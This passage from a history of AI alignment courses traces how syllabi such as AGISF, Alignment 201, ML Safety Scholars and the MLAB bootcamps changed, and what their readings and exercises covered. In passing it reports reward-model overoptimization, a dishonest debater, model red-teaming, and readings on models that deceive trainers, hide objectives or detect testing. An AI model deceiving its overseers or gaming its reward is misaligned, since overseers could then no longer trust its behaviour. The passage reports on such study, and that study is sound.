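| Governance and careers | *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (60); a post on grant-making (15) | Careers guide (30) |

Only four of the 16 new readings are about language models. All four describe work from 2022, so Ngo couldn't have assigned them in October 2021.

InstructGPT mostly replaced *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback*, the October 2021 reading on human feedback for language models. In that paper, OpenAI researchers trained a model to write summaries that people preferred. Ngo moved it to the further readings but kept an exercise in which participants had to explain why the summaries first improved and then got worse as the model was trained harder against its reward model. A reward model only approximates human judgement, so a system trained to keep increasing its score will eventually produce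 summaries that the reward model overrates.

The other two new readings that week used language models to help people check language models. In the work on critiques, a model pointed out flaws in a text, and people who saw its comments noticed more of them. In the work on red-teaming, one model wrote large numbers of test questions to find ones that led another model to give bad answers.

Inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries to infer someone's goal from how they behave, disappeared from that week's core readings. This approach was closely associated with CHAI at Berkeley. Assistance games had been required reading in the early syllabus and were still listed as a further reading in late 2022. The week that gained most of the language-model readings therefore dropped Berkeley's work on inferring goals from its core, not agent foundations.

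The method could in principle work on tasks that are too hard for people to judge, but Ngo thought the case for expecting success relied on implausibly accurate models of human irrationality. Suppose a chess player makes a move that loses the game. The player may have wanted to win and blundered, or may have wanted to lose. A machine can tell which only if it already knows something about the mistakes people make. Paul Christiano's essay on inferring goals, which Ngo added to the core, makes the general argument that even unlimited data about what someone would do would leave the problem of separating what they want from what they get wrong.

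The readings on inner alignment also changed, but they still weren't about language models. In October 2021 participants spent 75 minutes on *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a mainly theoretical paper by Hubinger and colleagues. In late 2022 they spent 25 minutes on experiments by Langosco and colleagues with trained game-playing agents. One agent learned to reach a coin that always lay at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully to the end and often ignored the coin. Participants could now see an example of what Hubinger and colleagues had predicted, but they read much less about why a more capable system might deceive its trainers, which was covered in a 15-minute essay by Jacob Steinhardt.

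Ngo made one earlier substitution in response to a former participant, who noticed when he published the October 2021 syllabus that *Will humans build goal-directed agents?* had become optional. The participant hadn't found the essay very convincing and didn't disagree with the choice, but was concerned that the week's remaining required readings assumed advanced AI would have large-scale goals. Ngo agreed and added Carlsmith's report to the required readings to cover the question. A year later, the report had also become optional, and Ngo's own paper on deep learning was required.

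### Why the count and the minutes disagree

Overall, the syllabus gained three readings on language models but lost 25 minutes of reading time on them. Most of the loss came from *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. Ngo assigned 45 minutes of the paper in October 2021, but only a five-minute blog post about it in late 2022. The paper describes how OpenAI researchers trained GPT-3 to summarise short sections of a book, then to summarise those summaries until it had one for the whole book. People could check each step without reading the entire book.

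That change removed 40 minutes, and dropping *Learning to Summarize* removed another 25. The four new language-model readings, all ten-minute blog posts, added 40. The total fell from 70 minutes to 45 (70 − 40 − 25 + 40).

Blog posts replaced some papers, but for debate, Ngo replaced a 15-minute blog post with a 35-minute reading from the original paper. He also added a follow-up on a problem found in experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater could make an argument so long and complicated that the honest debater knew it was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

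The untimed paper in week 4 could reverse the result for language models. Three of the four papers on offer were about them, and Ngo told participants who couldn't decide to read the one on critiques. If the chosen paper took 25 minutes, language models would be back at their October 2021 total of 70 minutes, and if it took an hour, they would have 105 minutes out of 705, or 15%. Research papers are long, so the typical participant who followed the instructions probably spent more time on language models in late 2022 than a participant a year earlier. *Week 4*, a set of undated notes that appears to follow this part of the course, summarises the full InstructGPT paper, including its method, results and limitations. It is unknown how many others read a full paper.

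Changes in Ngo's reading-time estimates also affect the totals. He assigned the same chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in October 2021 and late 2022, but his estimate for it fell from 45 minutes to 25. This accounts for the whole fall in reading time for the classical arguments, from 75 minutes to 55, since the three readings stayed the same. CUEA, an effective altruism group at Columbia University that borrowed heavily from AGISF, estimated 35 minutes for the chapter. Ngo's estimate for Rich Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* fell from 15 minutes to five. His estimate for *Embedded Agents* fell from 25 to 15, apparently for the same text.

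If *Embedded Agents* had stayed at 25 minutes, agent foundations would have had 35 to 40 minutes in late 2022, down from 55 in October 2021. That would have been a drop of about a third instead of about half.

The syllabus's total stated reading time fell by 80 minutes. Replacing nine readings with 16 others accounts for 15 of those minutes. The other 65 come from readings that stayed. Some had shorter estimates, and the book-summary paper was switched for its blog post, though a longer reading on debate partly offset these reductions. Participants on later runs sometimes found the estimates too low. Jones (2024), in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, reported that 3% of responses to an end-of-course survey included complaints about the intensity of the content or the accuracy of reading times.

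### Interpretability and agent foundations part company

In October 2021, interpretability and agent foundations shared week 6, under the title "Other paradigms for safety work". Ngo presented both as attempts to change how people do AI research. The week had two readings on interpretability (60 minutes) and two on agent foundations (55 minutes).

By late 2022 the whole week covered interpretability, with five readings totalling 95 minutes. *Zoom In* remained, and Ngo added an earlier article by Olah and colleagues on feature visualisation, which means generating images that strongly activate a chosen part of a network. In another reading, researchers looked for human chess concepts in the internal activity of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and tracked when those concepts appeared during training. Another essay by Olah compared understanding a network to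 reverse-engineering a computer program.

The only core reading on a language model that week was *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Meng and colleagues found where in the network a fact seemed to be stored, then changed the weights there. After one such edit, the model completed sentences as though the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. The reading took ten of the week's 95 minutes. The new week on interpretability therefore did little to move the core towards language models, and mostly gave participants more on image classifiers and a chess program. The further readings included more on language models, such as a study of how a small version of GPT-2 identifies which person a sentence refers to.

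Agent foundations moved to week 7, which it shared with governance and careers. *Embedded Agents* was still required, but *MIRI's Approach*, Nate Soares's essay on why MIRI looked for new mathematical frameworks, became a further reading. Participants chose one of three short posts on particular results to read in its place: one on logical induction, one on finite factored sets (Garrabrant's attempt to replace the standard mathematical framework for reasoning about cause and effect), and the post on agents' incentives.

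This replaced a defence of the research programme with a sample of its results. Participants could finish the core readings without meeting MIRI's main argument for doing the work, and few probably looked for it. Jones found that further resources on the March 2024 course rarely had more than 20 readers. Participants in 2022 may have been more diligent, but a text probably lost most of its readers when it was moved out of the core.

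Ngo wrote in his notes that agent foundations was less connected to existing systems than the approaches in earlier weeks, and that people disagreed about its relevance to deep learning. He didn't tell participants which side to take. One discussion prompt was to name historical cases in which a mathematical formalism had cleared up a confusing phenomenon, and to consider whether these should make people optimistic about agent foundations. Another, in week 3, was whether it was reasonable that most of the readings so far had assumed the current methods of deep learning.

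Governance lost more reading time than agent foundations in the same rearrangement. It went from four readings totalling 125 minutes in October 2021 to two totalling 50 minutes in late 2022. The biggest cut was Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 60-minute reading on the danger that a future invention could by default destroy civilisation. Participants interested in policy could by then take the governance track, so the cut in the technical course didn't mean the organisers cared less about governance. Agent foundations had no parallel track for beginners, although Alignment 201, a follow-up course that Ngo also compiled, had a track on it.

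### When in 2022 did the readings change?

The two syllabuses are about a year apart, and Ngo made the changes gradually. One reader worked through the course between July and early September 2022 and published summaries of most of the core readings. The reader reported that the curriculum changed during that time, which left some summaries missing. So there was no single mid-2022 syllabus, and a participant's reading list could have changed before the course ended.

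The Columbia adaptation gives some indirect evidence of an intermediate stage. CUEA compressed the readings into four weeks and followed them with four weeks of projects. The list is undated but includes an article from January 2022 and the study on editing facts in GPT. *MIRI's Approach* and *Zoom In* are both required, as they had been in AGISF in October 2021. The GPT study and *Learning to Summarize* are optional. InstructGPT isn't on the list. Participants who didn't know what current systems could do had to spend half an hour on examples, mainly GPT-3, as an introduction to capabilities rather than alignment.

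CUEA's organisers made their own choices, so their list can't show exactly what Ngo was assigning. But it is consistent with language-model papers entering AGISF first as optional readings and becoming core later in 2022. A note beside the GPT study supports this. The note describes an older paper about editing an image-generating network and adds that similar work existed for language models. The organisers seem to have copied it from AGISF's further readings and attached it to the newer study.

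### A choice in 2023

BlueDot Impact, which grew out of EA Cambridge, ran the next version from early 2023. Agent foundations was now an alternative to governance. *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, by a paid facilitator who had taken the course in 2021, lists governance (about 80 minutes) as the default for week 7 and agent foundations (about 100 minutes) as the alternative. The facilitator preferred governance, but the cohort chose agent foundations.

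People who took this option got more agent foundations than AGISF had ever assigned. By the facilitator's times, the unit took up 100 of the 670 minutes of core reading, or 15%. People who took the default got none, so the average depends on how many cohorts took each option, which is unknown. If a quarter of participants had chosen agent foundations, the average would have been 25 minutes, about the same as in late 2022. The average would have matched the 55 minutes of October 2021 only if 55% had chosen it.

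The heading also covered more than agent foundations. Of the seven main resources BlueDot Impact listed, five are on agent foundations: AIXI, *Embedded Agents*, logical decision theory, logical induction, and the diagrams of agents' incentives. Another, on reinforcement learning agents that avoid unwanted side effects, is closer to general deep learning, and Clifton's agenda on conflict between AI systems is a borderline case. The 100 minutes are therefore an upper limit on the time given to agent foundations. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 7*, the governance alternative, contained readings on how governments could monitor AI development and on verifying agreements about large training runs.

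The rest of the course moved much further towards language models than it had in 2022. The facilitator's list has 35 readings in the first six weeks, excluding optional readings and those meant only for people with advanced machine-learning knowledge. About 11 of the 35 (31%) are mainly about language models, compared with five of 30 (17%) in the first six weeks in late 2022, counted on the same basis. Scalable oversight now had two weeks. One included work on getting models to write out intermediate steps before answering, and on splitting a hard problem into easier ones. The other included a project that trained a language model to avoid describing injuries, while people and software tried to find prompts that made it fail.

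Some of Ngo's 2022 substitutions were later reversed. *Learning to Summarize* and a short video on inverse reinforcement learning returned to the main readings. InstructGPT is not on the facilitator's list. Its method remained central to the course, but participants could learn it from the older work on summaries.

Versions of the course also spread beyond BlueDot's own cohorts. In October 2023, the Centre for Effective Altruism (2023) linked to the alignment curriculum and to an alternative in which participants did all of each week's reading during a two-hour session.

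### After the agent foundations unit

BlueDot dropped the agent foundations unit when it redesigned the course for March 2024. Jones, who reviewed that curriculum for BlueDot, described sessions in which participants acted out a scenario about advanced AI, tried to break real models, and explored features inside a network. Participants often said they most enjoyed the sessions on scalable oversight and mechanistic interpretability because of their technical depth. However, some people in less technical cohorts found the interpretability readings hard, and an introduction to the subject was among the lowest-rated resources, at 3.7 out of 5.

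About 74% of participants attended the last session before the project phase, compared with BlueDot's estimate of 44% for the previous course in 2023, and the share who submitted a project rose from 17% to 36%. These increases can't be credited to the removal of agent foundations, because BlueDot had also changed the exercises and discussion activities, and the new course had one fewer session.

A later version of the syllabus began with language models, whereas a participant in 2021 could have finished the main readings without studying one. TAISI, an AI safety group in Toronto, ran a near-copy of this version over eight weeks in autumn 2025. The first week introduced large language models and the second introduced alignment. The next five were on RLHF, scalable oversight, robustness and control, mechanistic interpretability, and technical approaches to governance, and the last was about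 contributing to the field. No week was devoted to agent foundations. The governance readings in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 7* for that course covered computing power, watermarks for AI-generated content, and the testing of models.

A group called MAIA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology teaches a successor course that keeps the old name and some of the old outline. The summer edition of MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) still has separate weeks on outer alignment, inner alignment and threat models, followed by oversight, interpretability, governance and careers. Participants do all the work during the weekly meetings. That year's spring edition listed alignment auditing among the topics for the interpretability week. The summer edition replaced it with tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language, and the problem of models that can tell when someone is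 testing them. Most of the recommended readings for that week are about language models, including studies of hidden objectives and of models' ability to report on their own internal states.

Neither edition has a week on agent foundations, but MAIA's *Week 4* has core readings on two classical arguments, instrumental convergence and the orthogonality thesis. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an AI system could combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal. Participants have to explain both ideas and connect them to the failures in trained systems that they studied in the previous two weeks.

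## What did other courses and study guides put first?

In late 2022, AGISF taught participants a little agent foundations and gave them no practice at training a network. Whether they learned more theory or more engineering after that depended a good deal on which guide they used next. Several guides were available by then, and they differed on what an alignment researcher should learn first.

### Alignment 201

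Ngo compiled Alignment 201 in 2022 as a follow-up to AGISF. He assumed that readers had at least finished AGISF and taken one course on deep learning and another on reinforcement learning, or knew as much already. He thought most people who intended to work on alignment should get significantly more machine-learning experience before reading the whole curriculum, and should usually put their own engineering or research projects first.

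For the first five weeks, everyone read the same material, which covered the alignment problem in more depth, splitting up tasks so that people can supervise them better, preventing misgeneralisation, interpretability, and "reasoning about reasoning". For weeks 6 and 7, each reader chose one of three tracks: eliciting latent knowledge (getting a trained network to report what it knows when people can't check the answer), agent foundations, or the science of deep learning (which tries to explain why training produces the networks it does). The last two weeks were for a literature review or a project proposal.

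In Ngo's plan for *Alignment 201*, the three tracks were alternatives, so agent foundations filled two of the nine weeks for people who chose it and none for anyone else. BlueDot Impact's web version of the course numbers the tracks as units 6, 7 and 8, as if everyone took all three.

For those who chose agent foundations, BlueDot Impact lists four core texts with a total reading time of 2 hours and 50 minutes, about six times the late-2022 AGISF figure. Two of them, *Embedded Agency* and a blog post on logical induction, continue subjects that AGISF had introduced.

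The third text, *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, explains a theory for agents whose hypotheses are all incomplete. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to everything the agent might observe, and in a world much bigger than the agent, every such hypothesis is probably wrong somewhere. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can leave questions open. The agent picks the action whose worst expected result across the set is best.

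Suppose an agent knows only that the chance of rain is between 20% and 60%. Taking an umbrella is worth 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day is dry and 0 if it rains, so its expected value is between 4 and 8. The agent judges each option by its worst case, so it compares 4 with 5 and takes the umbrella. An agent that assumed a 40% chance of rain, the middle of the range, would expect 6 from leaving the umbrella at home and would go without it.

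The full theory is much harder than this, because it also has to explain how such an agent learns. In *Announcement Learning Theory Online Course*, Gergely and Kōshin later offered a 24-hour course for people with the skills of a university mathematics student, and it covered only the first part of the path from classical learning theory to infra-Bayesianism. A single text in Alignment 201 could hardly do more than introduce the idea.

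The fourth text is the transcript of a talk by Garrabrant on finite factored sets, which are a way of working out from statistics alone which of two things came first. Suppose someone sends a stream of ones and zeros, 90% of them ones, and a faulty line flips 10% of the digits at random. An observer who sees both streams, but doesn't know which is the original, can compare how often they disagree. The line flips 10% of the sent ones and 10% of the sent zeros. But only about 1% of the received ones differ from the original (0.01/0.82), compared with half of the received zeros (0.09/0.18). The errors are independent of the sent stream but not of the received one, which is evidence that the sent stream came first. Standard methods of causal inference can't determine a direction from two correlated variables alone, but Garrabrant's method also considers quantities calculated from them, such as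 whether they match.

An optional text by John Wentworth covered selection theorems, which are results about what kinds of agent a process such as evolution or training tends to produce. Wentworth had also written his own study guide.

None of the four core texts requires a reader to know how to train a neural network, so the prerequisites in deep learning and reinforcement learning made more sense for the other two tracks. A mathematics student who only wanted agent foundations could have reached it sooner through MIRI's research guide. Still, Ngo's order has some merit. He told readers not to assume that researchers agreed on the value of any approach, and to judge for themselves whether it might help with much more capable systems. That is hard to judge for someone who has never seen how current systems work.

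Ngo initially intended people to read Alignment 201 on their own, and planned to turn it into a discussion course after a small pilot.

### Introduction to ML Safety and the summer scholars

Ngo hadn't designed AGISF to teach programming or machine learning, and he sent people who mainly wanted those skills to other courses. In summer 2022 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit headed by Dan Hendrycks, paid undergraduates to take one, ML Safety Scholars (MLSS). The stipend was $4,500 for nine weeks of remote study at 30 to 40 hours a week. Applicants needed calculus, some programming, and either linear algebra or statistics, but no machine learning.

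The organisers argued in *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program* that much safety research deals with existing machine-learning systems, so people need the fundamentals before they can contribute. They also didn't think any university devoted several weeks to AI safety. Russell had taught graduate courses on it at Berkeley, but those would have been of little use to an undergraduate starting from calculus.

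| Weeks | Subject | Planned content |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Machine learning, with lectures from MIT | Simple classifiers, regression, gradient descent |
| 3–5 | Deep learning, with material from two universities and Hugging Face, a company that distributes models | Image classifiers, training methods, attention, language processing, an overview of reinforcement learning |
| 6 | ML safety | Risk management, robustness |
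| 7 | ML safety | Monitoring, alignment |
| 8 | ML safety | Systemic safety, further discussion of existential risk |
| 9 | Final project | A project of the student's own, optional at a cost of $500 from the stipend |

Hendrycks produced the lectures and assignments for weeks 6 to 8, which became public in August 2022 as Introduction to ML Safety. His course treats AI as one more hazardous technology and starts with models of how accidents happen. Robustness means that a system keeps working in unusual conditions or when something targets its weak points. Monitoring includes noticing abilities that a model's makers didn't expect. Alignment, with honesty as the example, shared a week with monitoring. Systemic safety concerns the setting in which people build and use AI, such as whether decision-makers have good information.

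Hendrycks's later textbook keeps most of these headings. The contents listed on the page *Print edition* also include "nines of reliability", an idea from safety engineering. The number of nines is −log₁₀ of the failure rate, so a system that works 99% of the time has two nines and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. Going from two to three adds only 0.9 percentage points of reliability but removes nine failures out of ten.

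The schedule has nothing on decision theory, logical uncertainty or embedded agency, and the weekly "conceptual" readings didn't fill the gap. In *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*, the programme's manager, Thomas Woodside, described them as broad pieces, such as Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, rather than particular research agendas. The course also covered language models only briefly. Students spent part of week 5 on attention and language processing, after spending much longer on image classifiers, and most of Hendrycks's topics apply to any kind of network.

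The deep-learning assignments were so hard that students fell behind, and Woodside estimated that they spent about two weeks on safety instead of three. If he ran the programme again, he would drop the two weeks of older machine learning to give deep learning and safety more time. As at RAISE, the prerequisites took up time meant for the main subject, though here the prerequisite was deep learning rather than logic.

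Two weeks at 30 to 40 hours a week is 60 to 80 hours, at least twice what a typical AGISF participant spent on readings, discussions and a minimum-length project combined. However, fewer than half of the graduates (47%) reported spending more than 30 hours a week, and 78% reported more than 20.

More than 450 people applied to MLSS, and the organisers admitted just over 100. Of these, 63 graduated and 41 dropped out. Many had assumed that the 30 to 40 hours stated in the application form was an exaggeration. In the final survey, 44 of the 63 graduates said the programme had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said it had made them think it was less important. Woodside wished he had assigned more counterarguments to the case for AI risk.

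The Center for AI Safety didn't repeat MLSS in 2023. Only people who already knew machine learning could take the safety part alone, which took much less time.

### Wentworth's study guide

Woodside believed knowledge of deep learning was important for every kind of safety research, including conceptual work. Wentworth, an independent researcher working on the theory of agents, agreed it was useful but gave it much less emphasis. His *Study Guide* (2021) was for students who hoped to work on "technical problems we don't understand", especially agency and alignment.

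He first listed what a demanding science degree might require of everyone: programming in several languages, data structures, linear algebra, mechanics and differential equations, multivariate calculus, convex optimisation, Bayesian probability, microeconomics, and practice in writing proofs. He next outlined an imaginary degree in alignment and agency. Machine learning was one of its 15 subjects, and the others included causality, information theory, algorithms, biology, economics, game theory, control theory, chaos and statistical mechanics. He then listed another 17 subjects, from quantum mechanics to robotics, for people interested in hard problems outside alignment.

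Wentworth recommended studying many fields. He argued that if the obvious tools were enough, someone would already understand the problem, so researchers have to borrow from other fields and can't know in advance which ones. He preferred breadth to depth because the first exposure to a subject teaches most of what one needs, namely what questions its practitioners ask and what tools they have. The details can be learned when they are needed. He advised students to keep a list of 10 to 20 hard problems in mind and try each new tool on one of them, since few courses teach people to apply ideas from one field to another. He traced his own main ideas about agency to many different sources.

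In the imaginary degree, biology supplies examples of agents that evolved, and economics supplies both examples and mathematics. Control theory covers systems as simple as a thermostat, which has to respond to cold without overshooting and then overcorrecting. Wentworth thought a successful theory of agency would very likely involve something like a market, as logical induction already did. To prepare for this, he set an exercise in which N economists each have a basket of goods and a set of preferences, and the student must work out who ends up with what.

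With two economists, the trade takes a few lines to work out. Suppose one has 12 beers, the other has 6 bags of nuts, and each wants to spend half their wealth on each good. If a bag costs p beers, the first economist has wealth worth 12 beers and keeps 6. The second has wealth worth 6p beers and wants 3p beers. There are 12 beers in total, so 6 + 3p = 12 and p = 2, and each ends up with 6 beers and 3 bags. With many people and less convenient preferences, the calculation needs convex optimisation, the mathematics of finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Wentworth wanted students to learn convex optimisation before they tried the general case.

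He grouped machine learning with biology and economics as a source of evidence about agents. He considered courses that taught students to call ready-made software "basically useless" for theoretical work. He wanted students to build networks from scratch and suggested lectures from before the deep-learning boom, when students still worked out the gradients by hand.

Wentworth's list overlaps less with MIRI's than one might expect, given that both are guides to theoretical work on agents. Both include Jaynes on probability. But Soares sent students to set theory, computability and mathematical logic. When a reader suggested a course on Gödel's theorems, Wentworth replied that the concepts were important but the careful proofs were extremely tedious. For self-reference, he recommended Douglas Hofstadter's popular book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. A student who followed Soares's list would have been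 ready for Löb's theorem and programs that cooperate by proof, while one who followed Wentworth's would have learned more about how cells regulate themselves.

The guide prepares people to do agent foundations but assigns hardly any, since nearly everything on it is a general textbook or university course. This reference classifies those as "governance and other", along with tutorials, so counting readings by category would miss the guide's purpose.

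One reader of Wentworth's study guide objected that nobody could cover so many topics in a reasonable time and that students would do better to find established mentors. Wentworth had already said in the guide that no one needed to study all of it and that the advice wasn't for people struggling with a normal course load.

Some people drawn to theory did use parts of MIRI's old guide, choosing according to taste. Udell (2022), in *Math Upskilling Notes*, drew on both that guide and Wentworth's plan, and posted notes on Halmos's *Naive Set Theory*, which was on MIRI's list; Sheldon Axler's *Linear Algebra Done Right*, which Wentworth had heard was good; and Jaynes, which was on both. Another learner, in *A few thoughts on my self study for alignment research*, picked whatever sounded interesting from the same two guides and also recommended reading some concrete results from alignment research.

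### Hilton's deep learning curriculum

On 13 July 2022 Jacob Hilton posted a curriculum titled *Deep learning curriculum for large language model alignment*. Of the guides in this section, it was the most clearly about language models. That October he co-authored a paper on what happens when developers optimise too hard against a reward model.

Hilton built his curriculum around papers and exercises, for people who were new to deep learning but already knew the basics. He warned that most would find it challenging without a mentor, and that the selection reflected his own tastes. The topics include transformers (the type of network behind GPT-3 and nearly all later language models), scaling laws, training on several processors at once, reinforcement learning and interpretability.

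In one learner's posted solutions, the first task was to build a transformer, check that it could learn to reverse a sequence, and train it on the complete works of Shakespeare. For scaling laws, which describe how a network's errors fall as it gets bigger, the learner trained image classifiers of different sizes on handwritten digits and plotted the results. Another exercise split a network's training among several processes and compared the speed with ordinary training. For reinforcement learning, the learner trained one program to balance a pole on a cart and another to land a simulated spacecraft. The spacecraft program used proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm that OpenAI had used in the last stage of training InstructGPT.

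A curriculum for language-model alignment could have someone spend days on handwritten digits and a toy spacecraft. Hilton chose subjects that are useful for work on language models, but small networks take less compute to train and illustrate the same principles. Several of these exercises would fall under general deep learning if counted by main system. Some would also count as ordinary tutorials, because training a program to land a spacecraft teaches nothing about alignment by itself.

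Hilton only posted the curriculum, and nobody had to take it, but it seems to have lasted well. By May 2024, 965 people had starred it on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source projects, though starring is closer to bookmarking a course than completing it. *ARENA 2.0*, a later bootcamp, based its teaching partly on the curriculum. In 2025, three years after Hilton posted it, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours still included it in its list *Want to upskill in technical AI safety*.

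### Columbia and Stanford

University groups had less time than Ngo did, and their students had many other commitments. CUEA, the Columbia group, planned for 3 to 3.5 hours a week, including an hour of discussion, and let people leave after the second week.

CUEA made its biggest cut to the material on learning from people and scalable oversight, where the 2017 paper on human preferences and the one on iterated amplification became optional. The required material was instead a set of summaries of seven proposals for safe AI, at about five minutes each, with two more the following week. The proposals ranged from debate to "STEM AI", a system trained only on science and engineering so that it learns little about people. The organisers admitted that the proposals could be hard to tell apart and advised participants to write a sentence or two on each.

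They kept an hour of *Risks from Learned Optimization* and warned that it was dense. They added an overview of the field by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda and an article on China's AI policy. The required readings come to about 526 minutes, counting five minutes for each of the seven summaries and leaving out the two later ones, which have no stated time. *MIRI's Approach*, the only reading on agent foundations, accounts for 25 of those minutes, or 5%.

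That share is close to AGISF's, but participants learned different things. The Columbia group read Soares's case for the research but no examples of it, because *Embedded Agents* wasn't on its list. AGISF's late 2022 readings included examples of the research but no case for it.

Gabriel Mukobi wrote *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering* (2022) partly to plan his own career and partly to work out how to support students in Stanford's AI alignment group. The guide has seven levels, and an introductory reading group such as AGISF is only the first. Levels 2 to 4 cover software engineering, machine learning and deep learning. Level 5 covers transformers, level 6 is reimplementing at least five published papers, and level 7 is original experiments. Mukobi estimated that each level would take 100 to 200 hours, or 700 to 1,400 in all, which is 16 to 32 months at ten hours a week.

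Mukobi gave a practical reason for the fifth level. Safety organisations doing prosaic alignment worked almost entirely on transformers, and he believed that Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, looked for people who could write one from scratch. He had also asked people at seven organisations, including Anthropic and DeepMind, what made a strong candidate, and they all mentioned the ability to read a recent paper and implement it efficiently. He presented theory as another career, suggesting that anyone who found the mathematics at level 3 really interesting might be suited to theoretical alignment research.

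Mukobi acknowledged that he wasn't yet a research engineer and hadn't done everything on his list. But the order of subjects in his guide led at least one reader to wonder whether to learn about transformers first. This reader had finished some reinforcement-learning projects and was about to start reimplementing papers. Mukobi replied that one could probably become a good engineer through reinforcement learning alone, but that new work in that area increasingly used transformers too.

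Mukobi had drawn on Charlie Rogers-Smith's June 2022 career guide, *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*. For readers who didn't yet know the arguments, Rogers-Smith recommended starting with Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning, along with introductions by Holden Karnofsky and Ngo. A newcomer who followed this advice would have first learned about alignment as a problem with trained networks.

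MLSS had the strictest requirements: students had to pass nearly all of their assignments to graduate and collect the final stipend. Readers of Wentworth or Hilton could stop at any point, and many probably did. The table therefore separates what organisers required from what authors only posted.

| Guide | Main category | Agent foundations | Language models | Required or posted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
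| Alignment 201 | General deep-learning, judging by its unit titles | 170 minutes, in one of three tracks | No separate unit | Posted at first, with a discussion course planned |
| ML Safety Scholars | Machine-learning tutorials (governance and other), then general deep-learning | None scheduled | Part of week 5 | Required of just over 100 admitted students |
| Introduction to ML Safety | General deep-learning | None scheduled | No separate module | Required within MLSS, posted for everyone else |
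| *Study Guide* | General textbooks (governance and other) | Preparation for it, with hardly any of its papers | None | Posted |
| Hilton's curriculum | Language-model, with many exercises on other networks | None | Its main subject | Posted |
| CUEA reading group | General deep-learning | 25 minutes | Alignment papers optional | Required of participants, who could leave after two weeks |
| *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering* | Programming and machine-learning tutorials (governance and other) | Theory mentioned as another career | Level 5 of 7 | Posted |

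## What did the coding bootcamps teach?

Mukobi believed that Redwood Research looked for people who could write a transformer from scratch, and Redwood also taught people to do this. In 2022 it ran two full-time courses in Berkeley called the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB). Participants spent most of each day writing code in pairs. They learned much more about building language models than about aligning them, and the published schedule included no agent foundations.

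### The first bootcamp

Habryka and Buck (2021), in *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*, invited applications for a three-week course starting on 3 January 2022. They wanted to bring people interested in alignment up to date with machine-learning engineering. They expected about 20 participants, but 28 took part, about two-thirds of them students. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood designed the curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, a co-founder of the coding school App Academy.

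The original plan was to spend one week on PyTorch, a popular library for building neural networks, one on building transformers and one on training them. It did not include interpretability or reinforcement learning. Redwood Research's *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley* lists both in its week-by-week outline of the finished course.

| Week | What participants worked on |
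|---|---|
| Preparation | Array programming in PyTorch |
| 1 | A program that renders images; ResNet, an image classifier; interpretability techniques on ResNet; optimisation algorithms; a simple copy of part of PyTorch; an optional day on programming graphics processors |
| 2 | The language model BERT; the language model GPT-2; further training of both; interpretability techniques on GPT-2; training with the data split among processors |
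| 3 | Splitting a network's layers among processors; splitting single layers among processors; deep reinforcement learning; reinforcement learning on language models; more transformer interpretability; an optional day on eliciting latent knowledge |
| 4 (optional) | Final projects and question sessions with alignment researchers |

In the first week, participants wrote every layer of ResNet themselves, then loaded the weights from a trained copy. If their code was right, the network could classify photographs immediately. They also wrote their own version of backpropagation, the procedure that works backwards through a network to find how much each weight contributed to an error.

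Participants built the two language models in the same way. BERT fills in missing words, and GPT-2 predicts the next word. For GPT-2 they also wrote beam search, a method for choosing a continuation several words long. Suppose the model gives "a" a probability of 60% and "the" 40%, but the most likely word after "a" has a probability of 30% and the most likely word after "the" has 90%. A program that always takes the most likely next word picks "a" and gets a phrase with a probability of 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%. Beam search keeps both first words for another step and finds the more likely phrase, which starts with "the" and has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%.

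Shlegeris thought people learned much faster by writing small pieces than by starting with whole papers, because they found out sooner whether each piece worked.

### Training a model to write full stops

In *Technical AI Alignment*, a post about favourite parts of the bootcamp, one participant described an exercise that used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write more full stops.

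Reinforcement learning needs a state, an action and a reward. Here the state was the text so far, the action was the next token, and the reward depended on the number of full stops in the output. A language model already gives a probability to every possible next token, so it can act as the agent without any redesign. The participant adjusted only its final layer, using a method called policy gradient. In this method, the model writes some text, the program scores it, and the training step makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. For each choice, the weights move in the direction

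R × ∇ log π(a | s).

Here π(a | s) is the probability the model gave action a in state s, R is the reward, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest.

In a simplified case, the model writes either a full stop, with probability p, or a word. It gets a reward of 1 for the full stop and 0 for the word. The average update to the score that determines p is then proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.09 when p is 10% and 0.25 when p is 50%. Learning starts slowly because the model rarely writes a full stop at first, so it rarely gets a reward.

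The participant printed ten completions of "Good morning" from before the training and ten from after it. The first ten varied widely and included a report of an arrest and an introduction to a programme about music production. Four of the second ten ended in long rows of full stops, as intended. The other six didn't have unusually many full stops and read like political news or official letters, on subjects such as President Trump and Britain's membership of the European Union.

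The participant couldn't explain this and wasn't convinced by the suggestion that news has shorter sentences. Another guess is that abbreviations contributed, since "U.S." contains two full stops and one completion had "U.." in its place.

The procedure resembles the last stage of RLHF, with a simple count in place of the reward model. The participant saw the result as a small example of the alignment problem, because the model had picked up behaviour that nobody asked for. But someone could do the same exercise purely to learn how to train a chatbot.

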